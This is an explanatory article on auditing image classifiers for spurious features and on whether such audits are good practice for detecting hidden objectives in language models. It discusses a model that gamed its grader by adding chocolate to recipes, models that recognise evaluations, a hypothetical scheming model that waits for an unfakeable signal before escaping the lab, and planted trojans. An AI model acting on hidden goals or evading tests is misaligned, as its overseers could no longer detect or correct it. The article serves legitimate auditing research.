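# Spurious-feature audits of image models as testbeds for detecting hidden AI objectives

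## Background: spurious features, neuron labels and hidden objectives

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bird". Classifiers often get the label right for a poor reason, such as relying on grass to identify dogs because the dogs in their training photographs tend to stand on it. A spurious-feature audit is an attempt to find such reasons inside the program and remove them. Some of the interest in these audits comes from AI safety researchers, who want to know whether a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) pursues an aim that it does not reveal. Both tasks involve looking inside a network for something that its answers may not show. Researchers disagree about how much skill with image classifiers helps with language models.

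### Image classifiers and their units

Nearly all modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions that depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, engineers run images that people have already labelled through the network, measure how wrong its answers are, and shift every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this until the network labels most of the training images correctly. The engineers never specify what makes something a dog, so the network can reduce its error by using any pattern that links the images to their labels.

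An image model computes in layers, each made up of units. A unit is a single neuron or channel, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A channel repeats the same calculation at every position in the image, so it outputs a grid of activations. A high activation means that the image contains the pattern the unit responds to. Units in early layers tend to respond to colours and edges, and units in later layers to objects or their parts. Some units respond to oddly specific things. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes one that activates on grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals nearby.

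### Core features and spurious features

A core feature is one that makes the label correct. A dog's shape is a core feature for the label "dog", and so are its limbs under the definition in *Salient ImageNet* (2021), because they are part of the dog. A spurious feature, which some researchers call a shortcut, is correlated with the correct label in the training data but does not make the label correct. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) gives the example of bird feeders, which appear in many photographs of hummingbirds, although a photograph of a feeder alone does not show a hummingbird. *DDB* (2025) gives a more troubling example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Most of the blond people in it are women with long hair, so gender and hair length are spurious features for the label "blond".

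Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The water is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, but if the task is to recognise the habitat, the water is core and the bird is spurious. An auditor therefore needs to know the task as well as the network to tell which features are spurious.

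The survey also traces where these pairings come from. Waterbirds spend their time on water, so that pairing exists in the world. Other pairings are accidents of collection, as when all the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature and none of the landbird pictures do. People can also create a pairing on purpose. For example, an attacker can paste a small coloured patch onto a few training images and label every one of them "horse". The trained network then behaves normally on ordinary pictures but answers "horse" whenever the patch appears. A planted behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off is called a trojan, and the trigger fits the definition of a spurious feature.

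Papers differ in how they use the term "spurious". *Spawrious* (2023), for example, calls a correlated feature spurious only if a classifier uses it to predict the class. A broader definition, based only on the data and the task, is more useful for audits. It leaves open whether a particular network relies on the feature, which is what the auditor has to find out.

### Two classifiers that agree until the pairing changes

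Suppose the task is to tell corgis from labradors. The correct label *y* is +1 for a corgi and −1 for a labrador. The core feature *c* is the shape of the dog, +1 for a corgi's shape and −1 for a labrador's. The spurious feature *s* is the background, +1 for a beach and −1 for snow. The shape always matches the label, so *c* = *y* in every image. The photographers happened to find most corgis on the beach and most labradors in the snow, so *s* = *y* in 95 of every 100 training images.

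Classifier A answers with *c* and classifier B answers with *s*. On the training images, A scores 100% and B scores 95%, so they agree on 95% of the images. If the photographers had been perfectly consistent, A and B would agree on every training image. On new photographs where *s* matches *y* in a share *q* of cases, A still scores 100% but B scores *q*. If corgis and labradors are spread evenly over both backgrounds, B does no better than chance. If every corgi is in the snow and every labrador is on the beach, B gets every picture wrong. *Spawrious* also tests classifiers by reversing the pairing in this way.

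Real networks usually mix the two. A simple model of the mixture is a score

*w*<sub>c</sub>*c* + *w*<sub>s</sub>*s*,

where the weights *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub> are positive or zero and the network answers "corgi" if the score is above zero. Wherever shape and background agree, the score equals (*w*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>s</sub>)*c*. Only the sum of the weights matters there. A network with weights 3 and 0 produces the same scores on those images as a network with weights 0 and 3, and both label every one of them correctly. All the information about how to split the weight sits in the five exceptional images out of a hundred, where the score becomes (*w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub>)*c* and comes out right only if *w*<sub>c</sub> is the larger.

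A outperforms B by five images in a hundred only if the network can always read the dog's shape. If dogs often stand half hidden or facing away, the network might read the shape correctly in only 90 images out of 100. Relying on shape alone would then score 90% in training and relying on the background alone would score 95%, so a procedure that minimises error would favour the background. The Darmstadt researchers list this kind of noise among the causes of the problem. They add that a spurious feature is often simpler to learn (a stretch of white is easier to detect than the outline of a corgi) and that a very large network can memorise the exceptional images one by one, so it doesn't need to learn the shape from them.

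An auditor who has photographs of corgis in the snow can run the network on them and count the errors, but must first know that snow is the property to vary. That is hard to know because a photograph has thousands of properties, and new test images from the same source carry the same pairings as the training images. The auditor can also look inside the network, because one that behaves like B has to detect the background somewhere between the picture and the answer. A network that behaves like A may also contain a unit that responds to beaches, without using it to produce answers. An auditor who finds such a unit therefore also has to switch it off, or change its activation, and see whether the answers change.

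### How a model labels a unit in words

Before any of that, someone has to work out what each unit responds to, and a network can have many thousands. An automated neuron label is a description in words, written by another model, of what makes a unit activate. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* set out an early procedure for open-ended labels, MILAN. It runs a large set of images through the network and keeps the 15 that activate the unit most, with a mask over each to mark the region responsible. A captioning model then proposes descriptions of what those regions have in common. Its training data came from people: the researchers showed such sets of regions for about 20,000 units to three annotators each and asked what the regions shared. Finally MILAN ranks the candidate descriptions *d* for a set of regions *E* by

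log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*).

The term *p*(*d* | *E*) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions with *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use *d* for any unit. Subtracting the second term, with a small weight (λ = 0.2), penalizes descriptions such as "objects" that would suit almost anything. Newer systems such as MAIA, an agent built on a model that handles both images and text, also run their own tests before choosing a label.

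A label of this kind is a guess based on a handful of examples. For one unit, human annotators wrote "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", while MILAN generated "noodle dishes". Some units have no simple description, such as one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. The MILAN researchers call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy, so an auditor who discards a unit because of its label may be relying on an incomplete or wrong description.

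### Hidden objectives and alignment audits

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour across many situations and that the model does not disclose when asked. People have them too. A financial adviser who earns a commission on certain funds may recommend them to a retired teacher, a young couple and a small charity, with a sensible reason each time. When asked about his recommendations, he talks about diversification. The commission explains all of the recommendations, but no single one is enough to reveal his motive. Similarly, the language model in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because the model had learned that this would earn a high score from the system that graded it.

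The resemblance to classifiers A and B is fairly close. A model with a hidden objective can give the same answers as a well-behaved one in every situation that its developers check, and different answers elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls this being "right for the wrong reasons". But a background is a part of the picture that anyone can point to, while an objective need not correspond to anything in the input. It may be detectable only from what a recipe, a poem and a piece of computer code have in common.

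An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviours. ("Alignment" is the match between what an AI system does and what its developers intend.) It is similar to a regulator investigating a financial adviser. The regulator sends in a client with an invented life story instead of relying on the adviser's word. She compares what he recommends with what he earns on it and, if the law allows, reads his private notes.

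Auditors of language models use both black-box and white-box tools. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor can chat with the model, or write the first words of its answer and let it continue. White-box tools read or change the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes steering vectors in this group. These are directions that an auditor adds to a model's activations to push it towards a particular behaviour. White-box tools belong to interpretability, the study of how to explain a network's internal computation in terms people can understand.

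The white-box tool closest to a neuron label is the sparse autoencoder. It exists because, as Anthropic notes, single neurons rarely correspond to one clean concept. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split another model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. It takes the list of activations *a* at some point in the model and rebuilds it as a sum of fixed directions,

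*a* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>n</sub>*d*<sub>n</sub>,

where nearly all the coefficients *z* are zero for any given input. Each direction is one feature. "Feature" here means a pattern inside the model, whereas a core or spurious feature is a property of the input. An auditor interprets such a feature much as MILAN interprets a unit, by collecting the inputs on which it is most active.

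Companies already audit their frontier models, the most capable systems they have, in similar ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI auditor agents that keep altering a task to look for a version that makes the model misbehave. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcripts of automated audits at Anthropic.

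### Practising on known flaws

When an audit of a frontier model finds nothing, the developers cannot tell from that result alone whether the model is clean or the audit was poor. Researchers therefore try out audit methods on testbeds, which are models or sets of models with a known flaw, to measure whether the methods find it. The flaw may be planted (put in on purpose by the experimenters) or natural (arising in ordinary training). Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes that success on a standard suite of testbeds should become the field's measure of progress.

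Auditing an image classifier for spurious features takes few resources. Researchers disagree about whether finding and removing these features, by labelling the network's units in words, is meaningful practice for using interpretability to find objectives that a frontier language model hides. Supporters argue that it is, because the auditor follows the same steps of describing the internals, picking out what does not belong and removing it, on a problem small enough to check. Sceptics reply that image audits miss the hard part, because the classifier does nothing to conceal a spurious feature, and a feature such as the image background is easy to recognise as irrelevant once somebody has named it. Other researchers would instead practise on language models with planted objectives, so that the exercise resembles the real task.

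Comparing them on ground truth, scale and adversarial pressure helps to decide between them. Ground truth is independent knowledge of what the flaw is, used to score an auditor's answer. Scale is the difference in size between an audit of a few dozen units and an audit of a whole frontier model. Adversarial pressure is anything, whether from training or from the model itself, that makes the flaw harder to find.

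That pressure can come from developers who train a model not to admit to something, or from a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Models are recognising tests more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. OpenAI warns that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look plainly artificial to the next.

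## How a spurious-feature audit of an image classifier works

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) audited a small classifier of dog images with MAIA, the agent that runs its own tests before it labels a unit. Better tools exist now, but the experiment is small enough to follow from beginning to end.

### The dog classifier

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. The researchers trained it on 22,810 pictures from Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds, and kept another 2,534 for validation. Each breed tends to appear against one kind of background in the training and validation pictures, and the pairings change in the test pictures. The network classified 73.1% of the test pictures correctly, while guessing would get about 25%. It had evidently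 learned something about dogs, and the changed backgrounds presumably account for many of its errors.

The network's final layer has 512 units. It gives each breed *k* a score, which is a weighted sum of their activations,

*b*<sub>k</sub> + *w*<sub>k1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>k2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k512</sub>*a*<sub>512</sub>,

and answers with the breed that scores highest. Here *a*<sub>j</sub> is the activation of unit *j* and *w*<sub>kj</sub> is its weight for breed *k*. An auditor can take a unit out of the decision by deleting its term from every sum and then fitting the remaining weights again.

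As a demonstration, the researchers ran the agent on only 50 of the 512 units. To choose them, they fitted the weights on the validation pictures with a penalty on their total size, so that the fit minimised

prediction error + λ × (sum of all |*w*<sub>kj</sub>|).

This is an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes the weights of less useful units to exactly zero. The researchers adjusted λ until 50 units still had non-zero weights. Because backgrounds match breeds in the validation images, a unit could keep a non-zero weight by detecting either dachshunds or the background they usually appear against.

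### Experimenting on one unit at a time

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. It studies a unit by writing short Python programs that can measure the unit's activation on any picture, fetch the pictures that activate it most, generate a new picture from a description, or edit an existing one. After each experiment, the agent revises its hypothesis and writes another program, until it is ready to give a conclusion. When it needs a description of some images, it can ask a second copy of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments, so that the current hypothesis does not bias the description.

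Suppose the pictures that most activate a unit all show dachshunds in the jungle. The unit might respond to dachshunds, to the jungle, or only to the combination. The agent can generate a dachshund on a beach and a bulldog in the jungle and compare the activations. If the unit is active for the first picture but not the second, it probably responds to the breed. According to the researchers, MAIA often tried all four breeds in different environments, and when the top pictures all shared a background, it tested whether the background caused the activation.

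The agent had to label each unit either "selective" or "spurious". A selective unit is active for exactly one breed, whatever the environment. The agent had to label every other unit spurious, including any it was unsure about. This rule rejects more than spurious features. A unit that responds to short legs would be active for both corgis and dachshunds, so the agent would have to reject it, even though short legs are a core feature. MAIA accepted 22 of the 50 units and rejected 28, some of which may have been useful units of this sort.

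The researchers then refitted the final weights on the validation pictures, using only the 22 accepted units. These pictures had the same misleading pairings as before, so the new classifier could not learn anything from them that the old one couldn't.

### How much the agent knew beforehand

The researchers write that they never told the agent what the spurious correlations were. The full prompt, in an appendix, does not pair any breed with a background, but it names the four breeds and lists the five environments in the data (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow). It also defines a unit as spurious if its activation depends on anything other than the dog, and it suggests testing the effect of "background features".

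Four breeds in five environments make 20 combinations, so an agent can test nearly everything the prompt leaves open by generating a few pictures of each. MAIA had to find out which units the background affected, but not that the background was the problem. An auditor of an unfamiliar network would not start with a list of possible factors to test.

The image generator also helped. The researchers stress that MAIA had no balanced data, meaning pictures in which breed and background are uncorrelated. But it could use the generator to make pictures of a corgi in any environment, which serves much the same purpose when testing a unit. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and version 1.4 had produced Spawrious, so MAIA's test pictures probably looked a lot like the network's training pictures.

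### What the controls rule out

Accuracy on the test pictures rose from 73.1% to 83.7%. Several things changed between the two measurements, so the researchers ran other versions of the final step to separate their effects.

| Units in the final step | Number of units | Pictures used to fit the weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units, original network | 512 | Unbalanced | 73.1% |
| All preselected units | 50 | Unbalanced | 77.9% |
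| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | Unbalanced | 70.5% (± 5) |
| Top 22 by ℓ1 penalty | 22 | Unbalanced | 75.7% |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | Unbalanced | 83.7% |
| ℓ1 penalty tuned on balanced pictures | 147 | Balanced | 83.0% |
| Top 22 by ℓ1 penalty | 22 | Balanced | 86.5% |

In the 50-unit row, preselection and refitting without any agent account for 4.8 of the 10.6 points of improvement. MAIA's contribution is better measured from that row's 77.9%, which makes it 5.8 points.

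Using fewer units was not enough to improve the classifier, even though a classifier with fewer inputs has fewer ways to go wrong. For the random row, the researchers drew 22 units at random 100 times and fitted the weights each time, and the average fell below that of the original network.

A third possibility is that MAIA simply kept the most informative units. To check this, the researchers increased the penalty until only 22 units had non-zero weights. The accuracy dropped from 77.9% to 75.7%, so the units that best predict the breed in unbalanced pictures are not the ones that predict it best when the backgrounds change. However, this comparison is imperfect because the researchers used the weights from the penalised fit directly, whereas they fitted the weights for MAIA's units without a penalty. The comparison with the random row is the fairest test of MAIA's choices because both used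 the same kind of fit, and the gap between them is 13.2 points.

The last two rows show what an auditor could achieve with balanced pictures. The researchers drew ten balanced sets of 320 pictures and averaged the results. In one version, they started with all 512 units and tuned the penalty for the best accuracy on balanced pictures, which typically left 147 units and gave 83.0%. In the other, they set the penalty to leave 22 units and got 86.5%. MAIA roughly matched the first method and came within three points of the second. An auditor who can collect 320 balanced pictures can therefore do as well or better with ordinary statistics. An agent is worth using when auditors can't collect such pictures or don't know what to balance.

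The 83.7% comes from a single pass over the 50 units, and the experiment measured only the final accuracy, not whether each of the 50 verdicts was correct. To test whether MAIA describes units correctly, the researchers built 85 artificial units out of object detectors, so they knew exactly what each one responded to. Human judges who compared pairs of descriptions with the true answer preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. MAIA also made mistakes. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that happened to activate the unit strongly, stopped experimenting, and gave a label that fitted that one picture.

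### An earlier audit of text in images

The MILAN researchers had already tried, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, to remove a spurious feature using labels alone. They took ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 training pictures each, and wrote the class name in the top-left corner of half the pictures. A new ResNet-18 trained on them could therefore learn to read the text instead of recognising the object. The researchers then wrote a random class name, usually the wrong one, on every test picture. The network scored 58.8% on these, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text.

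MILAN generated descriptions for 1,024 units, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers switched off each of these 300 units in turn and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out pictures without misleading text. They then deleted the units permanently, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by 4.9 points. When the researchers ignored the descriptions and applied the same ranking to all the units, accuracy rose by less than one point, so the descriptions helped.

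Even so, the audit recovered less than half of the 11.1 points that the network had lost because of the text. The researchers also needed the misleading pictures to know that 13 was the right number of units to delete. Without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points. The ranking may partly explain the limited recovery. It used held-out pictures from the training data, where the text is always correct, so a unit that the network relied on heavily for reading would have looked valuable and been kept longest.

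In a second audit, the researchers used MILAN on networks trained on a version of ImageNet with every face blurred for privacy. MILAN still found 142 units selective for faces, compared with 213 in the same types of network trained on ordinary photographs. Several seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. An auditor who looked only at the training pictures would have had no reason to expect such units, although the networks may not have used them.

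### Why a known feature is hard to remove

MAIA and MILAN both treat the unit as the thing to keep or delete. That works only if the spurious feature has units of its own. Suppose that *c* is the shape of the dog and *s* the background, as before, and that a network has two units with activations

*a*<sub>1</sub> = *c* + *s* and *a*<sub>2</sub> = *c* − *s*.

Deleting either unit leaves one that still mixes the two features, and deleting both also removes the information about the dog. The average of *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> is exactly the core feature *c*, so the network contains that feature intact, but deleting units cannot isolate it. Researchers call such features entangled.

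Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, measured how much this matters on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most birds appear against their usual habitat. They had the advantage of knowing that the background was the spurious feature and which background each picture had, and they had masks that marked the bird in each training picture. They estimated how strongly each pixel influenced each unit, then subtracted the average influence of the background pixels from that of the bird pixels. They kept the units that responded mostly to the bird.

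The usual measure on this benchmark is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background it classifies worst. This was 60.2% with all 2,048 units of a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, and 67.7% with only the best 100 units. The researchers then trained a linear transformation that collects information about the bird in one set of new coordinates and information about the background in another, much as averaging does in the example above. Using only the bird coordinates gave 78.7%, and reducing these to their 20 main components gave 81.7%. A classifier trained on balanced pictures, used to estimate the highest achievable accuracy, reached 82.9%.

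So perfect knowledge of the feature, applied unit by unit, recovered about a third of what was possible, and most of the rest depended on finding the right directions. This unit-by-unit approach works even less well in some other networks. In DINOv2, a more capable network that Meta trained without labels, keeping the units that attended most to the bird lowered the accuracy. Its units seem to mix core and spurious features. In such a network, even a correct label for every unit would not tell the auditor which ones to delete.

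### Directions and sparse features

Much of the work since 2025 looks for directions instead of units. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) applies a full cycle of detection and correction to skin photographs, images of the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. In the skin photographs, coloured plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions, and a network that has learned this may classify a melanoma as harmless because a plaster is next to it.

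The researchers first estimated how much each unit contributed to the network's answer for each picture, and grouped pictures with similar profiles. A small group far from the others suggests that the network reached those answers in an unusual way. One such group consisted of pictures with plasters. A person, preferably a medical expert, has to decide whether the unusual strategy is a bad one, because it may be a valid strategy that the network rarely needs.

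Next they trained a simple linear classifier to separate activations with the plaster from activations without it. Its weights form a direction *h*, and any new picture *x* with activations *a*(*x*) gets the score

*h*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *h*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *h*<sub>m</sub>*a*<sub>m</sub>(*x*).

An expert checks the highest-scoring pictures, corrects their labels, and fits the direction again. Directions were generally better than the best single unit at identifying the affected pictures. They also revealed rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. The researchers then corrected the network, either by training it to be less sensitive along *h* or by removing that direction from its activations. Both methods improved its accuracy on test pictures in which they had inserted the artefact into every class.

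Pahde and colleagues describe two weaknesses that matter for auditing in general. First, if a valid feature is entangled with the direction, the correction damages that feature too. Second, a spurious feature that dominates a class may not stand out. When they added artificial timestamps to gut images of one class, the timestamps did not always form a separate group, because relying on them had become the network's normal behaviour. A search for outliers therefore works best on a flaw that affects only some of the network's answers.

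Sparse autoencoders can also separate features that individual units mix together. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from a European symposium in April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained one on the activations just before a classifier's final step. They labeled a small number of images by whether the spurious feature was present and computed how strongly each autoencoder feature correlated with those labels. They then set the top 1% of features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest, and passed them to the original final step without retraining it.

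With only 25 marked pictures per group, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 33.5% to 74.9% on skin photographs and from 67.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. The results were weaker on AlexNet, an older network, where the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 20.2% to 41.2%, while retraining the final step on the same marked pictures reached 58.4%. The method also uses no descriptions in words. A person who already knows the spurious feature supplies the marks, and a correlation replaces the label used in MAIA's audit. The method therefore shows how to remove a spurious feature but not how to discover one.

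A network can also keep a feature and learn not to use it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, add a term to the training objective,

task error + λ × average of ν²,

where ν measures how much the network's output responds to the unwanted direction. They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training picture. With the penalty, DINOv2 reached the highest worst-group accuracy attainable in that setting, although dropping units had failed on it in 2023. On chest X-rays the researchers also automated the step of picking out the spurious features from a sparse autoencoder, and again reached the ceiling.

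Their results also suggest that simple deletion is not enough. After they projected the background direction out of the activations, a detector based on how activations vary together could still recover the background. An auditor who checks the repair with the same kind of linear detector that guided it would miss the remaining background information.

### When nobody has named the feature

MAIA started with the background as a suspect, and the sparse-autoencoder method needs marked pictures. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) sets a harder task. Its agent, SAIA, is given a model and the name of an object, and must find what else the model relies on to recognise that object. SAIA generates and edits pictures as MAIA does, but has access only to the model's output scores. In alignment-auditing terms it is a black-box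 tool, although it was developed from an agent that examined units.

SAIA's main addition is a test of its own conclusions. Once the agent has a hypothesis, a separate language model describes pictures that should score high and pictures that should score low, and an image generator produces them. If the scores do not separate as expected, the agent starts another round. In one example, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears in educational settings, but the test pictures scored highest when a child was playing with the bear, so it revised the hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

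To score the agent, the researchers built 130 models with 18 types of known reliance. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when some attribute is missing, so that a bird, for example, scores well only on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of a MAIA-style agent, the best of ten MAIA-style runs, and a MILAN-style method that uses only the top-scoring pictures. SAIA's lead was modest when a language model, given the true answer, compared descriptions of the models with strong reliance. It picked SAIA's description over each rival's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

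SAIA did worse when a model relied on two attributes. In five models the score was high only if both were present, and SAIA found both in four of them. In another five either attribute was enough for a high score, and SAIA found both in only one. The researchers suspect that the agent stops looking once it has found an explanation that works. The MAIA-style agent did not find both attributes in any of the ten models. The samples are small, but an auditor of a real network does not know how many spurious features it has, so finding one is a poor reason to stop looking.

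SAIA also found that widely used models rely on undocumented visual cues. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody had deliberately built in this reliance, so there was no known answer to check SAIA's descriptions against, but the scores rose and fell as expected from those descriptions.

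Other recent methods name the features they find earlier in the process. *S²COPE* (2026) trains a model to propose visual concepts for a collection of 29,967 skin images. Without any hint about artefacts, the model proposed phrases such as "green circular patch" for the coloured stickers that often accompany harmless lesions. People still used labels to choose which concepts to filter out. After filtering and retraining, adding a sticker to a correctly classified malignant lesion caused an error 59.9% of the time, down from 74.9%. Naming the feature was evidently much easier than removing its influence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) translates a medical network's activations into named clinical concepts and has experts change one concept at a time to see whether the prediction flips. It then uses the results to retrain the final step.

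### Removing one feature can expose another

Even a correct repair may make some answers worse. Suppose a dog classifier gives weight 1 to the dog's shape, 2 to the background and 2 to the colour of the collar. A picture of a corgi with the usual collar in an unusual place scores 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so the network labels it correctly. If an auditor removes the network's reliance on the collar, the same picture scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the network mislabels it, because one spurious feature, the collar, no longer offsets another, the background.

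In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves the exact conditions under which this happens in a simplified linear model, but also proves that the worst case never gets worse. In the example, a corgi with both the wrong collar and the wrong background scores −3 before the repair and −1 after it. Once the auditor removes the background too, every corgi scores 1. In general, the auditor can stop as soon as the core feature outweighs all the remaining spurious features. Experiments with deep networks on synthetic and real pictures showed the predicted pattern.

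Alavi's method, PEEL, therefore continues after the first success. It proposes edits to the training pictures, such as a new background, and ranks them by how much they change the network's output. It then retrains the network on the edited pictures and repeats the process until no edit changes the output more than an irrelevant one does. The procedure depends on a second model, which checks that each edit has left the animal intact. In a simulation with perfectly regular training data, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, although a penalty on large weights restored some tolerance for errors. With automatically generated edits, the method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but did worse than with exact edits made by people who knew how the benchmarks had been built.

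## The view that image audits are meaningful practice

The argument for practising on image classifiers is that they share a problem with frontier language models. A good model and a bad one can give the same answers on all the available data, so an auditor has to look inside to tell them apart. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, has developed this argument furthest.

### Why testing cannot separate the two models

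*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (Marks, 2025) pairs a medical image classifier with a scheming language model. If every chest X-ray showing pneumonia comes from hospital A and every other X-ray comes from hospital B, a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Collecting better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. The language model behaves well until it is certain that it has a real chance to do something catastrophic, such as escaping from the lab. Its developers can stage fake chances, but the model may be waiting for evidence that they cannot fake. The traditional example of such evidence is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored.

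In both cases the developers have no inputs on which a good model and a bad one behave differently, so training that rewards good outputs cannot favour the good model. Marks also expects ordinary training to beat interpretability where developers can easily see a problem in a model's behaviour. By that standard, an image audit is good practice only if the auditor has no pictures that show one of the spuriously paired features without the other. MAIA had an easier task because it could generate a corgi against any background.

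Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the argument a mathematical form. Let θ be a hypothesis about how a model would behave in every possible situation, and let *P*<sub>θ</sub> be the distribution of results that a fixed, finite set of tests would produce if θ were true. The tests can verify θ only if there is no other hypothesis θ′ with

*P*<sub>θ′</sub> = *P*<sub>θ</sub>.

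He proves that such rivals exist if the model can detect a signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use and is flexible enough to act on it. Passing the tests then shows only that the model belongs to a set of models that pass, some of which behave badly elsewhere. A classifier that relies on the background can pass without such a signal if every test picture shows the object against its usual background.

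The theorem shows what testing cannot do, but it doesn't show that looking inside a model would work better. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that it would in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted every training example. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to nest properly. The string "())(" is valid only under the first rule, but the training data contained no such strings.

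Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules give different answers, the models fell into distinct groups. Some counted, some checked the nesting, and a few used only the first symbol, a habit that had not shown up on familiar strings. The researchers then examined attention heads, the components that set how much each position in a string influences the answer. Some heads tracked nesting errors on familiar strings, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The heads therefore provided evidence about how a model would handle unfamiliar strings that its answers on familiar strings did not.

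However, some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted it. Switching off a head also had an effect on familiar strings that was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones. An auditor who switches off units in an image classifier but has only familiar pictures may therefore misjudge what those units do on unfamiliar ones.

### Hubinger's auditing game

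The idea of practising on planted flaws came partly from work on image models. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes an early version. At the time, Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI that measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher changed a network, for example so that it classified any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Olah hoped that reliable success at this would carry over to catching alignment problems. Hubinger adds that this use of interpretability requires that the AI not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

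In 2021 Hubinger proposed a three-player version for language models. The judge writes a specification of the intended behaviour, which can be as simple as completing text the way an average person on the internet would. The attacker produces a model that violates the specification, aiming for the worst violation that the auditor is likely to miss. The auditor can inspect the model's internals but gets no information about its training and no copy of the original model. The auditor must describe what is wrong, and the judge, who knows what the attacker did, scores the description.

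To win, an auditor must do more than notice that something is wrong. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains the model on media from one side of the political spectrum, and the auditor gets a medium-low score for reporting only that the model talks about politics too often. In another, the auditor looks inside the model, finds that its knowledge of national capitals is consistently wrong, and gets a high score.

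Hubinger preferred to let the auditor run the model on any input. He wanted the exercise to show that interpretability is useful, which it could not do if the rules banned every other method. The attacker therefore has to plant a flaw that ordinary testing won't find. If that is too hard, the judge can restrict the auditor's inputs, for example to text from Reddit when the flaw appears only on other kinds of text.

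A large model also has flaws that nobody planted, so an auditor may report a real flaw and still miss the intended one. Hubinger suggested that the attacker could plant larger flaws, or that the judge could let the auditor sample outputs from a reference model. In the longer term, he wanted to train a language model to play the auditor. He thought even failure would be informative, because researchers would then have a specific attack that no auditor could find.

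### A smaller problem with two classifiers

Marks reduced the problem further in 2024, under the name "discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers". The auditor gets two classifiers, *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, a description of the task in words, and a set of ambiguous inputs on which

*C*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *C*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) for every input *x*.

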